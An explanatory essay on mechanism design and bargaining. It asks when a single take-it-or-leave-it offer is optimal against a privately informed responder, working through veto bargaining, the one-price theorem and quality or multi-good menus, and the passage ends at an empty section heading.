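# Whether a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal is an optimal mechanism when a bargaining partner holds private information

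## The bargaining problem, and the 1978 answer when nothing is hidden

In bargaining, often one party proposes terms and the other can only accept or refuse them. A seller names a price for a used bicycle, and a buyer pays it or walks away. Congress passes a bill, and the president signs or vetoes it. The responder usually knows something the proposer would like to know. Only the buyer knows what the bicycle is worth to her, and only the president knows how far policy can move before she would prefer the status quo. Economists call this knowledge *private information*, and what the responder knows about herself (that she values the bicycle at $100, say, or prefers a certain level of spending) her *type*. The proposer can make one final offer, or offer several options and let the responder pick.

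Single take-it-or-leave-it proposals and menus of options are both common. As examples of single proposals, Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, list treaties that a legislature may reject but not modify, budgets that a board puts to the voters, and committee bills that reach the floor under a rule against amendments. As examples of menus, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, cite salespeople who show a customer a handful of products and search committees that put forward more than one candidate. A bill that authorises spending up to some amount is also a menu, since an executive who controls the agencies can pick any figure below the cap.

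*Proposer* makes the offer, and *Vetoer* can refuse it. In a sale, the seller is Proposer and the buyer is Vetoer. The *status quo* is what happens if Vetoer refuses everything, such as the seller keeping the bicycle or the old law staying in force. Vetoer holds the private information. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, study the reverse case, in which the proposer knows more about the policies on offer and the responder has to wonder why he picked this one. That problem is about trust and needs a different analysis.

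### Mechanisms and menus

A *mechanism* is any rule that turns the parties' messages into an outcome, possibly by lottery. Price tags, sealed bids and lengthy haggling are all examples. The idea comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, whose work the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reviewed in *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007). A *menu* is a simple mechanism in which Vetoer picks one option from a set or refuses them all. A *single proposal* is a menu with only one option besides the status quo.

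Suppose the seller has no use for the bicycle, and the buyer values it at $100 or $20 with equal probability. (Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), uses the same two values for the buyer, but its seller also has private information.) The seller could post a menu with two options, the bicycle for $60 or a $10 raffle ticket that wins it half the time. A buyer who values the bicycle at $20 expects to break even on the ticket and would lose $40 by buying outright. A buyer who values it at $100 expects to gain $40 either way, and we can assume she buys outright.

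The menu is *incentive compatible*, meaning that no type gains by choosing the option meant for another type. It also satisfies the *participation constraint*, meaning that no type is worse off than under the status quo. The outright price cannot rise above $60 while the ticket stays on the menu, because the $100 buyer would then switch to the ticket. So she keeps $40 that a seller who knew her value would have taken. This is her *information rent*, the gain a party keeps because the other side does not know its type.

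The menu earns the seller $35 on average. A single price of $100 earns him $50 on average, since half of all buyers pay it, and a single price of $20 earns him $20. No mechanism earns him more than $50 here, which is a special case of a general result about selling one good.

"Optimal", though, can mean best for Proposer or best for the two parties combined. The price of $100 is best for the seller, but half the time it leaves the bicycle with a seller who has no use for it, when the buyer would have paid $20. Seller and buyer together gain $50 on average at a price of $100, and $60 at a price of $20, where the sale always happens. A mechanism can therefore be best for Proposer without producing the largest total gains, and a claim that a single proposal is "optimal" is ambiguous unless it specifies which meaning is intended. Most of the theory of take-it-or-leave-it offers concerns what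 is best for Proposer.

There are endlessly many ways to haggle, so nobody can show that no mechanism beats $50 by checking them one by one. The *revelation principle*, which several economists found independently in the 1970s, makes the search manageable. In any equilibrium of a mechanism, meaning a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone, each type of buyer sends some message. The designer can replace this mechanism with one in which the buyer just reports a type and a machine sends the message that type would have sent. If she could gain by reporting a false type, she could also have gained in the original mechanism by sending that type's message, and the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium. So honesty is optimal in the new mechanism, and it leads to the same outcome as before. A designer therefore loses nothing by considering only mechanisms in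 which people report their types and have no reason to lie.

Myerson gives an example that happens to end in a single price. The seller values an object at $0 or $80, the buyer values it at $20 or $100, and all combinations are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between. This seemingly fair rule gives the seller a reason to lie. Against an honest buyer, a seller whose true value is $0 expects $30 from telling the truth and $45 from claiming $80. If the seller always claims $80, the buyer does best to be honest, and the object sells for $90 exactly when she values it at $100. A mediator who ignored the seller's report and announced a price of $90 would get the same result without any lying.

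When the parties bargain over a policy and no money changes hands, the principle reduces mechanisms without lotteries to menus. Suppose such a mechanism assigns a policy $\alpha(v)$ to each type $v$ of Vetoer, and list all the policies it assigns. Incentive compatibility means that each type likes her own policy at least as well as anything else on the list, and the participation constraint means that she likes it at least as well as the status quo. So Proposer can offer Vetoer the list instead and get the same policy from every type. Conversely, any menu defines a mechanism that gives each type her favourite item. As Kartik and colleagues put it, Proposer's problem becomes one of delegation, of deciding how much to let Vetoer choose.

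They caution that the revelation principle does not justify ignoring lotteries. A mechanism with lotteries amounts to a menu of gambles over policies. The Senate votes on something close to a gamble over ideologies when a president nominates a judge with a thin written record.

All of this assumes that Proposer can *commit*, meaning that he announces the rule and then follows it whatever he learns. In the bicycle sale, if the buyer refuses at $100, the seller learns that the buyer's value is $20 and would now like to offer a lower price. A $100 buyer who expects this has a reason to refuse as well. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) traces the problem to the revelation principle. An honest report reveals the agent's type to the designer, and if he cannot promise not to use that information, she may have reason not to report honestly. Proposer must therefore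 be able to commit to letting a refusal stand, as well as to honoring the option that Vetoer picks.

### Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter

The modern study of take-it-or-leave-it offers in politics starts from a case with no private information. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, considered an official who controls what voters vote on. Their typical "agenda setter" is a school superintendent who wants the largest budget he can get. He proposes one figure in a referendum. If a majority rejects it, spending reverts to a level set by law, which he cannot influence. He knows the voters' preferences exactly.

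The setter's power comes from the fallback, because the worse it is for voters, the more they will accept to avoid it. One of the paper's examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The more decrepit the old bridge, the more expensive the new one that voters will approve, although on ordinary cost-benefit reasoning the best size for a new bridge worth building does not depend on the old one. Romer and Rosenthal saw a possible test in Oregon, where the fallback for a school district's budget grew by 6 per cent a year from a base tied to its spending in 1916. Districts that had spent little in 1916, many of them with a fallback of zero, should have larger school budgets today, other things being equal. Romer and Rosenthal also considered "zero-base budgeting", a reform then before Congress under which programmes would have to be justified from zero every five years.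 They concluded that a fallback of zero could strengthen the agencies the reform was supposed to discipline, if legislators would hate to lose their programmes.

Later authors usually replace the electorate with one Vetoer, which makes the logic easy to see. A policy is a number $a$. The status quo is 0, Proposer's ideal policy is 1, and Vetoer's ideal policy is $v$, which both of them know. Each prefers policies closer to their own ideal, and Vetoer minds a miss equally in either direction. She therefore accepts $a$ if it lies no further from $v$ than 0 does. For positive $v$ that means any policy from 0 to $2v$, and Proposer picks the one nearest to 1:

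- if $v$ is negative, he offers 0 (or nothing, which comes to the same);
- if $v$ lies between 0 and 1/2, he offers $2v$;
- if $v$ is above 1/2, he offers 1.

If $v = 0.3$, Proposer offers 0.6, which is as far above Vetoer's ideal as the status quo is below it. She is indifferent and, by the usual convention, accepts. If $v = 0.8$, she would accept anything up to 1.6, but Proposer offers only 1, his own ideal, which leaves her much better off than the status quo. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2019), in slides for *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, write that Proposer extracts all the surplus in this benchmark. That is a little loose, because when $v$ is above 1/2 he gets everything he wants, but Vetoer also gains since their interests partly coincide.

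When $v$ is known, a menu cannot do better for Proposer than a single offer. Whatever the menu, Vetoer ends up with one policy, and she must like it at least as well as 0. Proposer could have offered that policy alone, and his best policy among those she would accept is the one in the list above. Extra items can only hurt him. For example, if he adds 0.3 to the offer of 0.6, the Vetoer with $v = 0.3$ chooses 0.3.

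Proposer cannot gain by offering a gamble either, at least when both sides have *quadratic losses*, meaning that each party loses $d^2$ from a policy at distance $d$ from its ideal. Vetoer then accepts a gamble only if the expected value of $a^2$ is at most $2v$ times the expected value of $a$. Since the mean of a square is never below the square of the mean, the average policy in an acceptable gamble cannot exceed $2v$ when $v$ is positive. Proposer also dislikes risk, so he would rather propose that average for certain, and Vetoer would accept it. When $v$ is negative, the same inequality implies that the average cannot exceed 0.

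Cameron and McCarty report a result by the political scientist David Primo that Proposer makes the same offer as in the one-shot game even if he can return with a new bill after each veto, for any finite number of rounds or forever. Proposer learns nothing from a refusal when he already knows $v$, so the worry about commitment does not apply here. Vetoes never occur in this model, because Proposer never makes an offer that he knows will fail. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the power of real presidents' vetoes cannot be inferred from how often they use them, since the president in the model moves policy without ever vetoing a bill.

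The single proposal is best for Proposer, but it need not maximize total gains, even when nothing is hidden. Let $v = 1/2$. Proposer offers 1 and bears no loss, while Vetoer loses 1/4. At a policy of 3/4, each would lose 1/16, or 1/8 together, half the previous total. Vetoer would accept 3/4, but Proposer has no reason to offer it, and Vetoer cannot pay Proposer to do so. Both policies are efficient in the weaker sense that no other policy would suit both parties better. Adding up the losses also assumes that they can be measured on a common scale, which is a stronger assumption here than in a sale, where both sides count in dollars.

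### The running example

We use a running example to compare Proposer's options once $v$ is hidden. Vetoer's ideal policy $v$ is uniform on $[-1, 1]$, Proposer's ideal is 1, and both have quadratic losses, so Proposer's payoff from policy $a$ is $-(1-a)^2$. He would get $-1$ if the status quo always stayed in place and 0 if he could dictate policy.

Suppose first that both parties know $v$ before Proposer makes his offer. Half the time $v$ is negative, policy stays at 0, and he gets $-1$. A quarter of the time $v$ lies between 0 and 1/2, and he gets $-(1-2v)^2$. In the remaining quarter he gets 0. The density of $v$ is 1/2 throughout, so his expected payoff is

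$$-\frac{1}{2} \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\int_0^{1/2} (1-2v)^2\,dv \;=\; -\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{12} \;=\; -\frac{7}{12} \;\approx\; -0.583.$$

*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) gives a formula for ideals that are uniform between any negative lower limit and 1. When the limit is $-1$, the formula yields the same figure. Most of Proposer's loss comes from the Vetoers with negative ideals, whom he cannot move. The Vetoers he has to compromise with add only 1/12 to his loss.

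Vetoer's expected payoff in the same situation is $-5/24$ (about $-0.208$), compared with $-1/3$ if the status quo always stayed in place. Her whole gain of 1/8 comes from cases where $v$ is above 1/2, because below that Proposer's offer gives her the same payoff as the status quo.

Proposer's payoff also cannot exceed $-7/12$ when Vetoer knows $v$ and he does not. Any mechanism he designs must still leave every type of Vetoer at least as well off as the status quo does, and the 1978 offers already give him the highest payoff he can get from each type under that condition. This argument requires Vetoer to know her own ideal. If she is unsure of it, she will accept any offer that beats the status quo on average, given her beliefs, and Proposer may then be able to do better than $-7/12$.

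## 1979 to 1983: why one price is the best way to sell one good

Between 1979 and 1983, three papers showed that for any menu a seller with one good might offer, some single price earns him at least as much. This is true even though any single price is too high for some buyers, who walk away, and lower than others would have paid. In the bicycle example, the menu earned the seller less than the single price did.

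In the basic version, the good is indivisible and worthless to the seller. The buyer knows her value for it, $v$, which lies between 0 and 1. The seller knows only the distribution $F$, where $F(v)$ is the probability that her value is at most $v$. If she gets the good with probability $q$ and pays $t$ on average, she gains $qv - t$ and he gains $t$. A menu is a list of pairs $(q, t)$, and posting a price $p$ means offering only the pair $(1, p)$. By the revelation principle, any way of haggling amounts to a menu with one pair for each possible value of $v$.

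### Waiting, bidding and haggling

Stokey (1979), in *Intertemporal price discrimination*, asked whether a seller should lower his price over time, so that keen buyers pay more and the rest wait. If the seller can commit to all his future prices in advance, his best plan is to charge the ordinary monopoly price forever, as Deb (2014) recounts in *Intertemporal Price Discrimination with Stochastic Values*. Everyone who will ever buy then does so immediately. Deb finds this surprising because a discount promised for the distant future would add some sales and tempt few people to wait.

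The result is easier to understand if we treat waiting as a kind of lottery. If both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year, a purchase 14 years from now is worth about half as much to each of them as the same purchase today, and so is a coin toss that decides whether the purchase happens today. A falling price is therefore a menu of lotteries, and a proof that no menu of lotteries beats a single price also shows that lowering the price over time doesn't beat it.

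That equivalence requires the buyer and seller to be equally patient. Landsberger and Meilijson (1985), in *Intertemporal Price Discrimination and Sales Strategy under Incomplete Information*, showed that varying the price over time is optimal if consumers discount the future more than the seller does, because delay then deters keen buyers from waiting for a lower price at less cost to the seller. *Intertemporal Price Discrimination and Consumer Demand* (1997) mentions falling costs as another reason to change the price. The equivalence also requires the buyer's value to stay the same. Deb studies a buyer whose value may change at a random moment, and finds conditions under which the seller should start with a low introductory price and then raise it permanently.

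Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, asked the broader question of which auction earns the most from any number of bidders. With one bidder, the answer is a single price. If her value is uniform between \$0 and \$100, the seller should ask \$50, which earns him \$25 on average. With several such bidders, he should sell to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, but never for less than \$50, however many bidders there are.

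Riley and Zeckhauser (1983) studied haggling in *Optimal Selling Strategies*. Their seller meets buyers one at a time and pays to bring each one into the shop. He can commit to any bargaining procedure, such as alternating offers with the buyer and breaking off talks at random, inviting bids and accepting each with an announced probability, or lowering the price by unpredictable steps. Haggling can make keen buyers pay more and teach the seller about his market. But it also encourages buyers to refuse a high price in the hope of a lower one, and Riley and Zeckhauser proved that the resulting loss always outweighs the gain from charging different buyers different prices. The seller therefore does best to quote one price and turn away anyone who refuses it.

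A seller who wants to learn buyers' values still has no reason to haggle, because he can learn from refusals while losing almost no profit. After a buyer refuses his price, he asks her to name an offer $m$ and promises to accept it with probability $\alpha m$, where $\alpha$ is tiny. If her value is $v$, her expected gain is $\alpha m(v - m)$, which is greatest at $m = v/2$, so her offer reveals her value. The chance of acceptance is too small to make other buyers refuse the original price. Riley and Zeckhauser call this scheme "predominantly a theoretical nicety", and they show that a single price for each buyer remains optimal even if buyers only answer yes or no.

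The price may differ from one buyer to the next. With values uniform on $[0, 1]$, the seller should ask the last buyer for 0.5. If many more buyers are available and each costs 0.01 to attract, he should ask for close to 0.9, because he loses little when someone refuses. He may even raise his price after a refusal. Suppose he thinks that everyone probably values the good at 0.5, but that there is one chance in ten that he is in a richer market, where nine buyers in ten value it at 1 and the tenth values it at 0.1. He starts just below 0.5. Only a buyer in the richer market would refuse that price, so after a refusal he asks the next buyer for almost 1.

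Riley and Zeckhauser found one advantage in a softer approach. If the number of buyers is limited, the seller may gain by keeping the right to call back someone who refused. In their example with two buyers, this raises his expected profit from 44/64 to 47/64. The first buyer risks losing the good to the second, so the scheme works like an auction and earns as much as the best possible one. The advantage depends on this rivalry, so it does not arise with a single buyer.

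### Why no menu does better

The proof starts from incentive compatibility. Let $q(v)$ and $t(v)$ be the probability and payment that the buyer with value $v$ chooses, and take a second type with a lower value $w$. Neither may prefer the other's option:

$$v\,q(v) - t(v) \;\ge\; v\,q(w) - t(w), \qquad w\,q(w) - t(w) \;\ge\; w\,q(v) - t(v).$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the payments leaves $(v - w)\,(q(v) - q(w)) \ge 0$. So a buyer with a higher value must have at least as high a chance of getting the good.

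The same inequalities determine the payments. Let $U(v) = v\,q(v) - t(v)$ be the buyer's gain, which is her information rent. Rearranging gives

$$(v - w)\,q(w) \;\le\; U(v) - U(w) \;\le\; (v - w)\,q(v).$$

As $w$ approaches $v$, the bounds close in, and the rent must grow at the rate $q(v)$. It follows that $U(v) = U(0) + \int_0^v q(x)\,dx$, which economists call the envelope formula. The participation constraint requires $U(0)$ to be at least zero, and the seller has no reason to make it larger. The payment is therefore

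$$t(v) = v\,q(v) - \int_0^v q(x)\,dx.$$

Once the seller has decided how likely each type is to get the good, he has no further choice about what to charge. If he gives one type a better chance of getting it, he must leave more rent to every higher type.

This formula also makes revenue linear in the purchase rule $q$. Averaging two purchase rules averages their payments, and therefore their expected revenues.

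Now consider what a posted price does. At a price of $p$, buyers below $p$ get nothing and buyers above it get the good for certain, so the purchase rule jumps from 0 to 1 at a cut-off. Every other rising rule is a mixture of such cut-offs. Take a menu that gives a half chance to buyers with values between 1/4 and 1/2, and certainty to those above. The seller could produce the same chances by tossing a coin between a price of 1/4 and a price of 1/2. In general, he can draw a price at random in such a way that it is at most $v$ with probability $q(v)$. A buyer with value $v$ then buys with probability $q(v)$, exactly as under the menu. (If the menu leaves even the keenest buyer with less than a full chance, he sometimes draws a price that nobody would pay.)

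The random price earns the same expected revenue as the menu because the purchase rule is the same and the buyer with value 0 still gains nothing. That revenue is an average of what the individual prices would earn, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one of those prices must earn at least as much as the whole menu.

The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution, which can have gaps, several peaks or only two possible values, as in the bicycle example, where no menu could beat \$50. But if values have no upper limit, there may be no best price. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives an example where the chance that the buyer's value exceeds $r$ is $r^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A price of $r$ then earns $r^{1-\alpha}$ on average, so a higher price always earns more.

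The proof is a case of Bauer's maximum principle, which *Extreme Points and Majorization* uses to study a family of economic problems. Under suitable conditions, a linear objective reaches its maximum at an *extreme point*, meaning an option that is not a mixture of other options. Among rising purchase rules, the extreme points are the cut-offs. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes the same structure in auctions, where the only truthful auctions with one bidder are take-it-or-leave-it offers and random choices among them. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, treat a seller designing a menu of lotteries as choosing a distribution of posted prices.

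### The virtual value, and a test of one menu

The mixture argument proves that a best price exists without finding it. For that, Myerson and Riley and Zeckhauser rewrote the revenue formula. Let $f(v)$ be the density of values. Changing the order of integration gives

$$\text{expected revenue} = \int_0^1 q(v)\,\psi(v)\,f(v)\,dv, \qquad \psi(v) = v - \frac{1 - F(v)}{f(v)}.$$

The function $\psi(v)$ is the *virtual value*. If the seller serves the buyer with value $v$, he can collect $v$ from her, but he must leave more rent to every buyer with a higher value. Those buyers make up a share $1 - F(v)$ of the population. The fraction in $\psi(v)$ is this loss per buyer served. *Optimal Mechanism Design with Risk-loving Agents* (Nikolova, Pountourakis and Yang, 2018) describes the virtual value as the marginal revenue from giving the good to a buyer with value $v$. It can be negative even though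 every buyer would pay something.

If the virtual value rises with $v$, the seller should sell exactly when it is positive. When values are uniform on $[0, 1]$, $\psi(v) = 2v - 1$, so the best price is 1/2. Half of all buyers pay it, and the seller earns 1/4 on average.

Suppose the seller turns his single price of 1/2 into a menu by adding a lottery ticket that costs 1/8 and has a 1/2 chance of winning the good. Buyers with values between 1/4 and 1/2, who used to buy nothing, now buy the ticket. They are a quarter of all buyers, so this brings in 1/32. But the ticket also attracts buyers with values between 1/2 and 3/4, who used to pay 1/2 and now pay 1/8. They are another quarter, and the seller loses 3/32 on them. His revenue falls from 1/4 to 3/16.

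He can reduce the loss by lowering the price of a sure purchase to 3/8, the best price to combine with this ticket. Buyers above 1/2 then buy outright, and those between 1/4 and 1/2 take the ticket. He earns $\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{3}{8} + \frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{8} = \frac{7}{32}$, still less than 1/4. This scheme is equivalent to the coin toss between prices of 1/4 and 1/2, and 7/32 is the average of what those prices earn, 3/16 and 1/4. It is also a form of haggling, in which the seller asks for 3/8 and, if the buyer refuses, tosses a coin to decide whether to sell her the good for 1/4.

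Even when buyers fall into two distinct groups, a menu can tie with the best single price but cannot beat it. Suppose three quarters of buyers have values uniform on $[0, 1/4]$, and one quarter have values uniform on $[1/4, 1]$. The virtual value is positive between 1/6 and 1/4, negative between 1/4 and 1/2, and positive again above 1/2. The seller would like to skip the buyers between 1/4 and 1/2 while serving some with lower values, but cannot, because incentive compatibility requires that the purchase probability not fall as the value rises. A price of 1/6 and a price of 1/2 both earn 1/12, and no price earns more. A menu that mixes the two also earns 1/12.

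When the virtual value sometimes falls as the buyer's valuation rises, Riley and Zeckhauser use a proof that they credit to the economist Barry Nalebuff. The seller wants the purchase probability as low as possible where the virtual value is negative and as high as possible where it is positive. Because the purchase probability cannot fall as the valuation rises, the best rule consists of flat steps. For any step between two jumps, the seller should raise it to the height of the next step if serving those buyers adds to revenue on balance, and lower it to the height of the previous one if serving them reduces revenue. Either change removes a jump, and the seller can repeat this until only one jump, from 0 to 1, is left. Myerson instead averages the virtual value around any range where it falls, so that the result never falls.

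These results do not rule out student discounts, because a seller can limit a discount to people with a student card, whereas anyone can buy a lottery ticket. If the seller in the two-group market could check which group a buyer belongs to, he would charge 1/8 in one group and 1/2 in the other, and his revenue would rise from about 0.083 to about 0.130.

In the uniform example, a price of 1/2 gives the seller 1/4 and the buyer 1/8 on average, for a total of 3/8. A price of zero would raise the total to 1/2, because the good would always change hands. The two meanings of "optimal" therefore lead to different prices here, but neither requires a menu. A single price is also optimal for any fixed weighting of his revenue and her gain, because her expected gain, like his expected revenue, is linear in the purchase rule.

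One price is not always best if the seller must leave buyers some minimum gain on average, although Riley and Zeckhauser say in a footnote that it is. Choosing at random between a price that leaves buyers too little and one that leaves them more than the minimum can earn more than any single price that meets the requirement.

### What the proof assumes

The good may have value to the seller, and that value may even depend on the buyer's type. Riley and Zeckhauser allow the profit he expects after a failed sale to vary with the value of the buyer who refused, though economists often assume that it does not. The seller then subtracts this profit from each type's virtual value. His objective is still linear in the purchase rule, so a single price is still optimal and only its level changes.

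The assumption of linear payoffs matters much more. The proof treats a random price as equivalent to its average, but a buyer who dislikes risk does not. In the bicycle sale, suppose the \$100 buyer is so cautious that she judges any gamble by its worst outcome. The seller offers a choice between buying the bicycle for just under \$100 and taking a 90 per cent chance to buy it for \$20. The cautious buyer pays nearly \$100 to avoid the gamble, while the \$20 buyer accepts it. The seller earns almost \$59 on average, compared with \$50 from the best single price. Riley and Zeckhauser note that a seller can take nearly all the gains from trade when buyers are strongly averse to risk. *Possibly Final Offers* examines a seller who leaves it uncertain whether an offer is his last, and finds that this tactic also depends on risk aversion.

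When buyers enjoy risk, the seller can do better than a fixed price. Nikolova and colleagues replace the price of 1/2 with an equal chance of paying 0 or 1. The average payment is the same, but the gamble appeals to more buyers. For one form of risk-loving preferences, and with a cap on payments, they prove that the seller should still make everyone the same offer, with a random price, rather than use a menu.

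Payoffs can also be nonlinear for reasons unrelated to risk. In *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?*, Bergemann, Cai and colleagues (2022) study a seller of information. The buyer willing to pay the most is torn between two actions, and willingness to pay falls linearly as a buyer's belief moves towards certainty in either direction. The seller must therefore satisfy reluctant buyers at both ends of the range, and sometimes earns more by selling partial information alongside complete information.

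The proof also assumes that walking away is worth zero to every type of buyer. If buyers privately know what their outside options are worth, the menu affects who takes part as well as what they choose. *Revenue Maximization for Buyers with Costly Participation* (2021) shows that one price is not generally optimal in that case, but it is under certain conditions, for instance if outside options are independent of values and the distribution of values has a suitable shape.

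The result also assumes that the seller has no outside evidence of the buyer's value. Myerson gives an example with two bidders who each value an object at either 10 or 100, and whose values tend to match. The seller makes any bidder who reports 10 accept a bet. The bidder pays 30 if the other reports 100 and receives 15 if the other reports 10. A bidder with the low value breaks even on average. A bidder hiding a high value expects to lose 15, because the other bidder's value is probably high too. This expected loss removes the temptation to lie, and the seller collects the full value of the object. The same method would work on a single buyer if the contract could depend on later evidence of the buyer's value.

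Holding firm on a price requires commitment. Riley and Zeckhauser conjecture, from evidence they admit is anecdotal, that this is why large stores with reputations post fixed prices while the owner of an antique shop on a country road haggles. A passing motorist has no reason to believe that a lower price today would ruin the owner's reputation. They also find flexible prices in unexpected places, including big-city hotels.

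Finally, the seller must have one good, and buyers must differ along one dimension. The step that turns menus into random prices works because buyers can be ranked from least keen to most keen. With two goods, one buyer may value the first more and the second less than another buyer does, so the two can't be ranked. Rochet and Thanassoulis show in *Intertemporal price discrimination with two products* that Stokey's result can then fail, and the seller may do best to offer a choice between the whole bundle now and a bundle with one part delivered later. *Extreme Points in Multi-Dimensional Screening* (2024) finds that theory makes almost no general prediction about the best way to sell several goods, because the candidates for an optimal mechanism include ones arbitrarily close to every mechanism that buyers would accept and answer honestly. Even a seller with a single product may want a menu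 if he can make it in several qualities.

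## 1978 to 2026: when a seller earns more from several options

The one-price theorem assumes that a 50% chance of getting the good is worth half as much to the buyer as getting it for certain, and costs the seller half as much to provide. Cost rarely rises in proportion to quality, because each improvement to a product tends to cost more than the last. Mussa and Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978) studies a seller who knows how tastes vary across the market but cannot tell buyers apart before they buy. Such a seller often earns more by offering a line of products of different quality than by offering one product.

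### One product in several qualities

Suppose a buyer's value $v$ is uniformly distributed on $[0, 1]$, and she would pay up to $vq$ for a product of quality $q$, which costs the seller $q^2/2$ to make. Halving the quality halves what she would pay but cuts the cost by three quarters.

If the seller knew $v$, he would make her a product of quality $v$, where the last improvement is worth exactly what it costs, and charge her $v^2$. When he doesn't know it, the argument about rents from the one-price proof still applies. Each unit of quality for type $v$ brings in only her virtual value, $2v - 1$, once he subtracts the extra rent he must leave to everyone above her. He therefore chooses her quality to maximize

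$$(2v-1)\,q - \frac{q^2}{2},$$

which gives $q(v) = 2v - 1$ for values above 1/2 and nothing for the rest. Her payment works out at $v^2 - 1/4$. The keenest buyer gets quality 1 for 3/4, and a buyer with $v = 3/4$ gets quality 1/2 for 5/16. The seller's profit is

$$\int_{1/2}^1 \frac{(2v-1)^2}{2}\,dv = \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.083.$$

With a single product, the seller would serve every buyer above some cut-off $c$ at a price of $cq$ and earn $(1-c)(cq - q^2/2)$. The best quality for a given cut-off is $q = c$, and the best cut-off is 2/3. So he would sell quality 2/3 at a price of 4/9 and earn 2/27, about 0.074. He would earn an eighth more with the full menu.

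The full menu includes that same best single product, quality 2/3 for 4/9, along with cheaper and more expensive versions. With 648 buyers spread evenly over the range (a number chosen to keep the figures whole), the seller earns 48 from the single product and 54 from the menu. Buyers with values between 1/2 and 2/3, who used to buy nothing, now buy cheaper versions, which adds 8 to profit. Those between 2/3 and 5/6 switch to cheaper versions, which reduces profit by 4, and those above 5/6 switch to more expensive ones, which adds 2.

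The seller trades off sales to low types against the rent he leaves to high types. Any version good enough to attract buyers with low values also tempts buyers with higher values, so he makes the cheap versions worse than he otherwise would. The buyer with $v = 3/4$ gets quality 1/2, although she would pay more than the cost of raising it to 3/4. Only the buyer with the highest value gets the quality she would get if the seller knew her value, because no buyer with a higher value could be tempted by her version.

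Much of the gain comes from adding just one more version. The best pair has qualities 2/5 and 4/5, at prices of 0.24 and 0.56:

| Offer | Seller's profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.111 |
| Two versions | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Full menu | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.125 |

With no private information, the total would be 1/6, or about 0.167. In this example, the seller and the buyers as a group both do better with the full menu than with the single product. No individual buyer loses, because the old product is still on sale at the old price. Other menus are worse for buyers, as a later example shows.

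Lahr, Niemeyer and Pycia (2026) point out in *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* that a competitive market would also offer a range of qualities in this example, because the efficient quality differs from buyer to buyer. The variety is therefore not due to private information. The seller's ignorance instead lowers the quality of most versions and excludes buyers below 1/2.

They credit Maskin and Riley (1984) with a similar analysis in which buyers value each additional unit of a good less than the one before. The example above fits that case if we relabel its variables. Let each unit cost 1 to make, and let $x$ units be worth $v\sqrt{2x}$ to the buyer. The profits are the same as before, and the best menu has quantity discounts. A package of 1/8 of a unit sells for 2.5 per unit, and a package of half a unit sells for 1.5 per unit.

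If the cost were proportional to quality, up to some maximum, the seller would again offer only one version. Sandmann (2023) finds that a single version is best if the surplus from quality (utility minus cost) levels off faster for higher types, and a continuous range is best if it levels off more slowly for them. The example fits the second condition because surplus keeps rising until quality reaches $v$, which is larger for higher types.

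### Several goods

With several goods, a menu can earn more than a single offer even if every cost and payoff is linear. Suppose a seller has two goods that cost nothing to make. The buyer's values for them are independent and uniform on $[0, 1]$, and the buyer values the pair at the sum of their separate values. Selling each good separately for 1/2 earns 1/2 on average. Selling only the pair, for about 0.816, earns 0.544. The optimal menu, which Lahr and colleagues take from Manelli and Vincent, offers either good for 2/3 and both for about 0.862, and earns 0.549.

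The one-price proof fails with two goods because buyers can no longer be ranked by how keen they are. No random price for the pair can reproduce the outcome of a menu from which a buyer who values the goods at 0.9 and 0.1 buys only the first, while a buyer with the reverse values buys only the second.

To find out how large the best menu can get, Lahr and colleagues ask what happens when a seller adds an inferior version of something he already sells. For example, a seller who charges 1/2 for a good might also sell, for 0.225, a ticket that wins it half the time. That is slightly less than half the good's price, and buyers with values between 0.45 and 0.55 take the ticket. Adding the ticket never raises the seller's revenue. In this case it has the same effect as tossing a coin between prices of 0.45 and 0.55, and it lowers his revenue by 1 per cent. With half the discount, he would lose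 only a quarter as much.

With two goods, the seller can replace this ticket with a range of slightly different ones, some offering a little more of the first good and others a little more of the second. Each buyer can be drawn as a point in a square, with her two values as coordinates. The buyers who take any of the new tickets fill a thin band with curved edges, whereas a finite menu always divides the square along straight lines.

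The next step changes the population slightly by moving a few buyers from just below each curved edge to just above it. Under the large menu, every buyer who crosses an edge pays more. A finite menu can't line up its straight boundaries with the curves, so it gains from very few of these moves. If the band has width $\varepsilon$, the new tickets bring a loss of order $\varepsilon^2$ in the original population and a gain of order $\varepsilon^{7/4}$ from the buyers who moved. Any menu with a fixed number of items gains at most an amount of order $\varepsilon^{15/8}$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, $\varepsilon^{7/4}$ is the largest of the three, so the large menu earns more than any menu with that fixed number of items.

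So for any number $k$, every population has others arbitrarily close to it for which no menu of $k$ items is optimal, and this remains true after further small changes to those populations. Lahr and colleagues conclude that optimal menus are *generically* infinite, a technical term that does not mean almost every real market needs an infinite menu. A population with finitely many types of buyer can also approximate any given population, and some finite menu is optimal for it. The proof does not directly cover the case where the seller knows that the two values are independent, although Lahr and colleagues expect that it can be adapted.

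The theorem also does not measure how much a seller loses by keeping his menu short. In the uniform example, one price for the pair earns 99 per cent of the maximum. *Optimal mechanisms with simple menus* (Wang and Tang, 2018) recounts two results by Hart and Nisan which show that the loss depends on how buyers' values are distributed. Selling the two goods separately always earns at least half the maximum if the values are independent, but if they are correlated, there are cases where finite menus cannot guarantee any fraction of it.

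### When one price for several goods is still best

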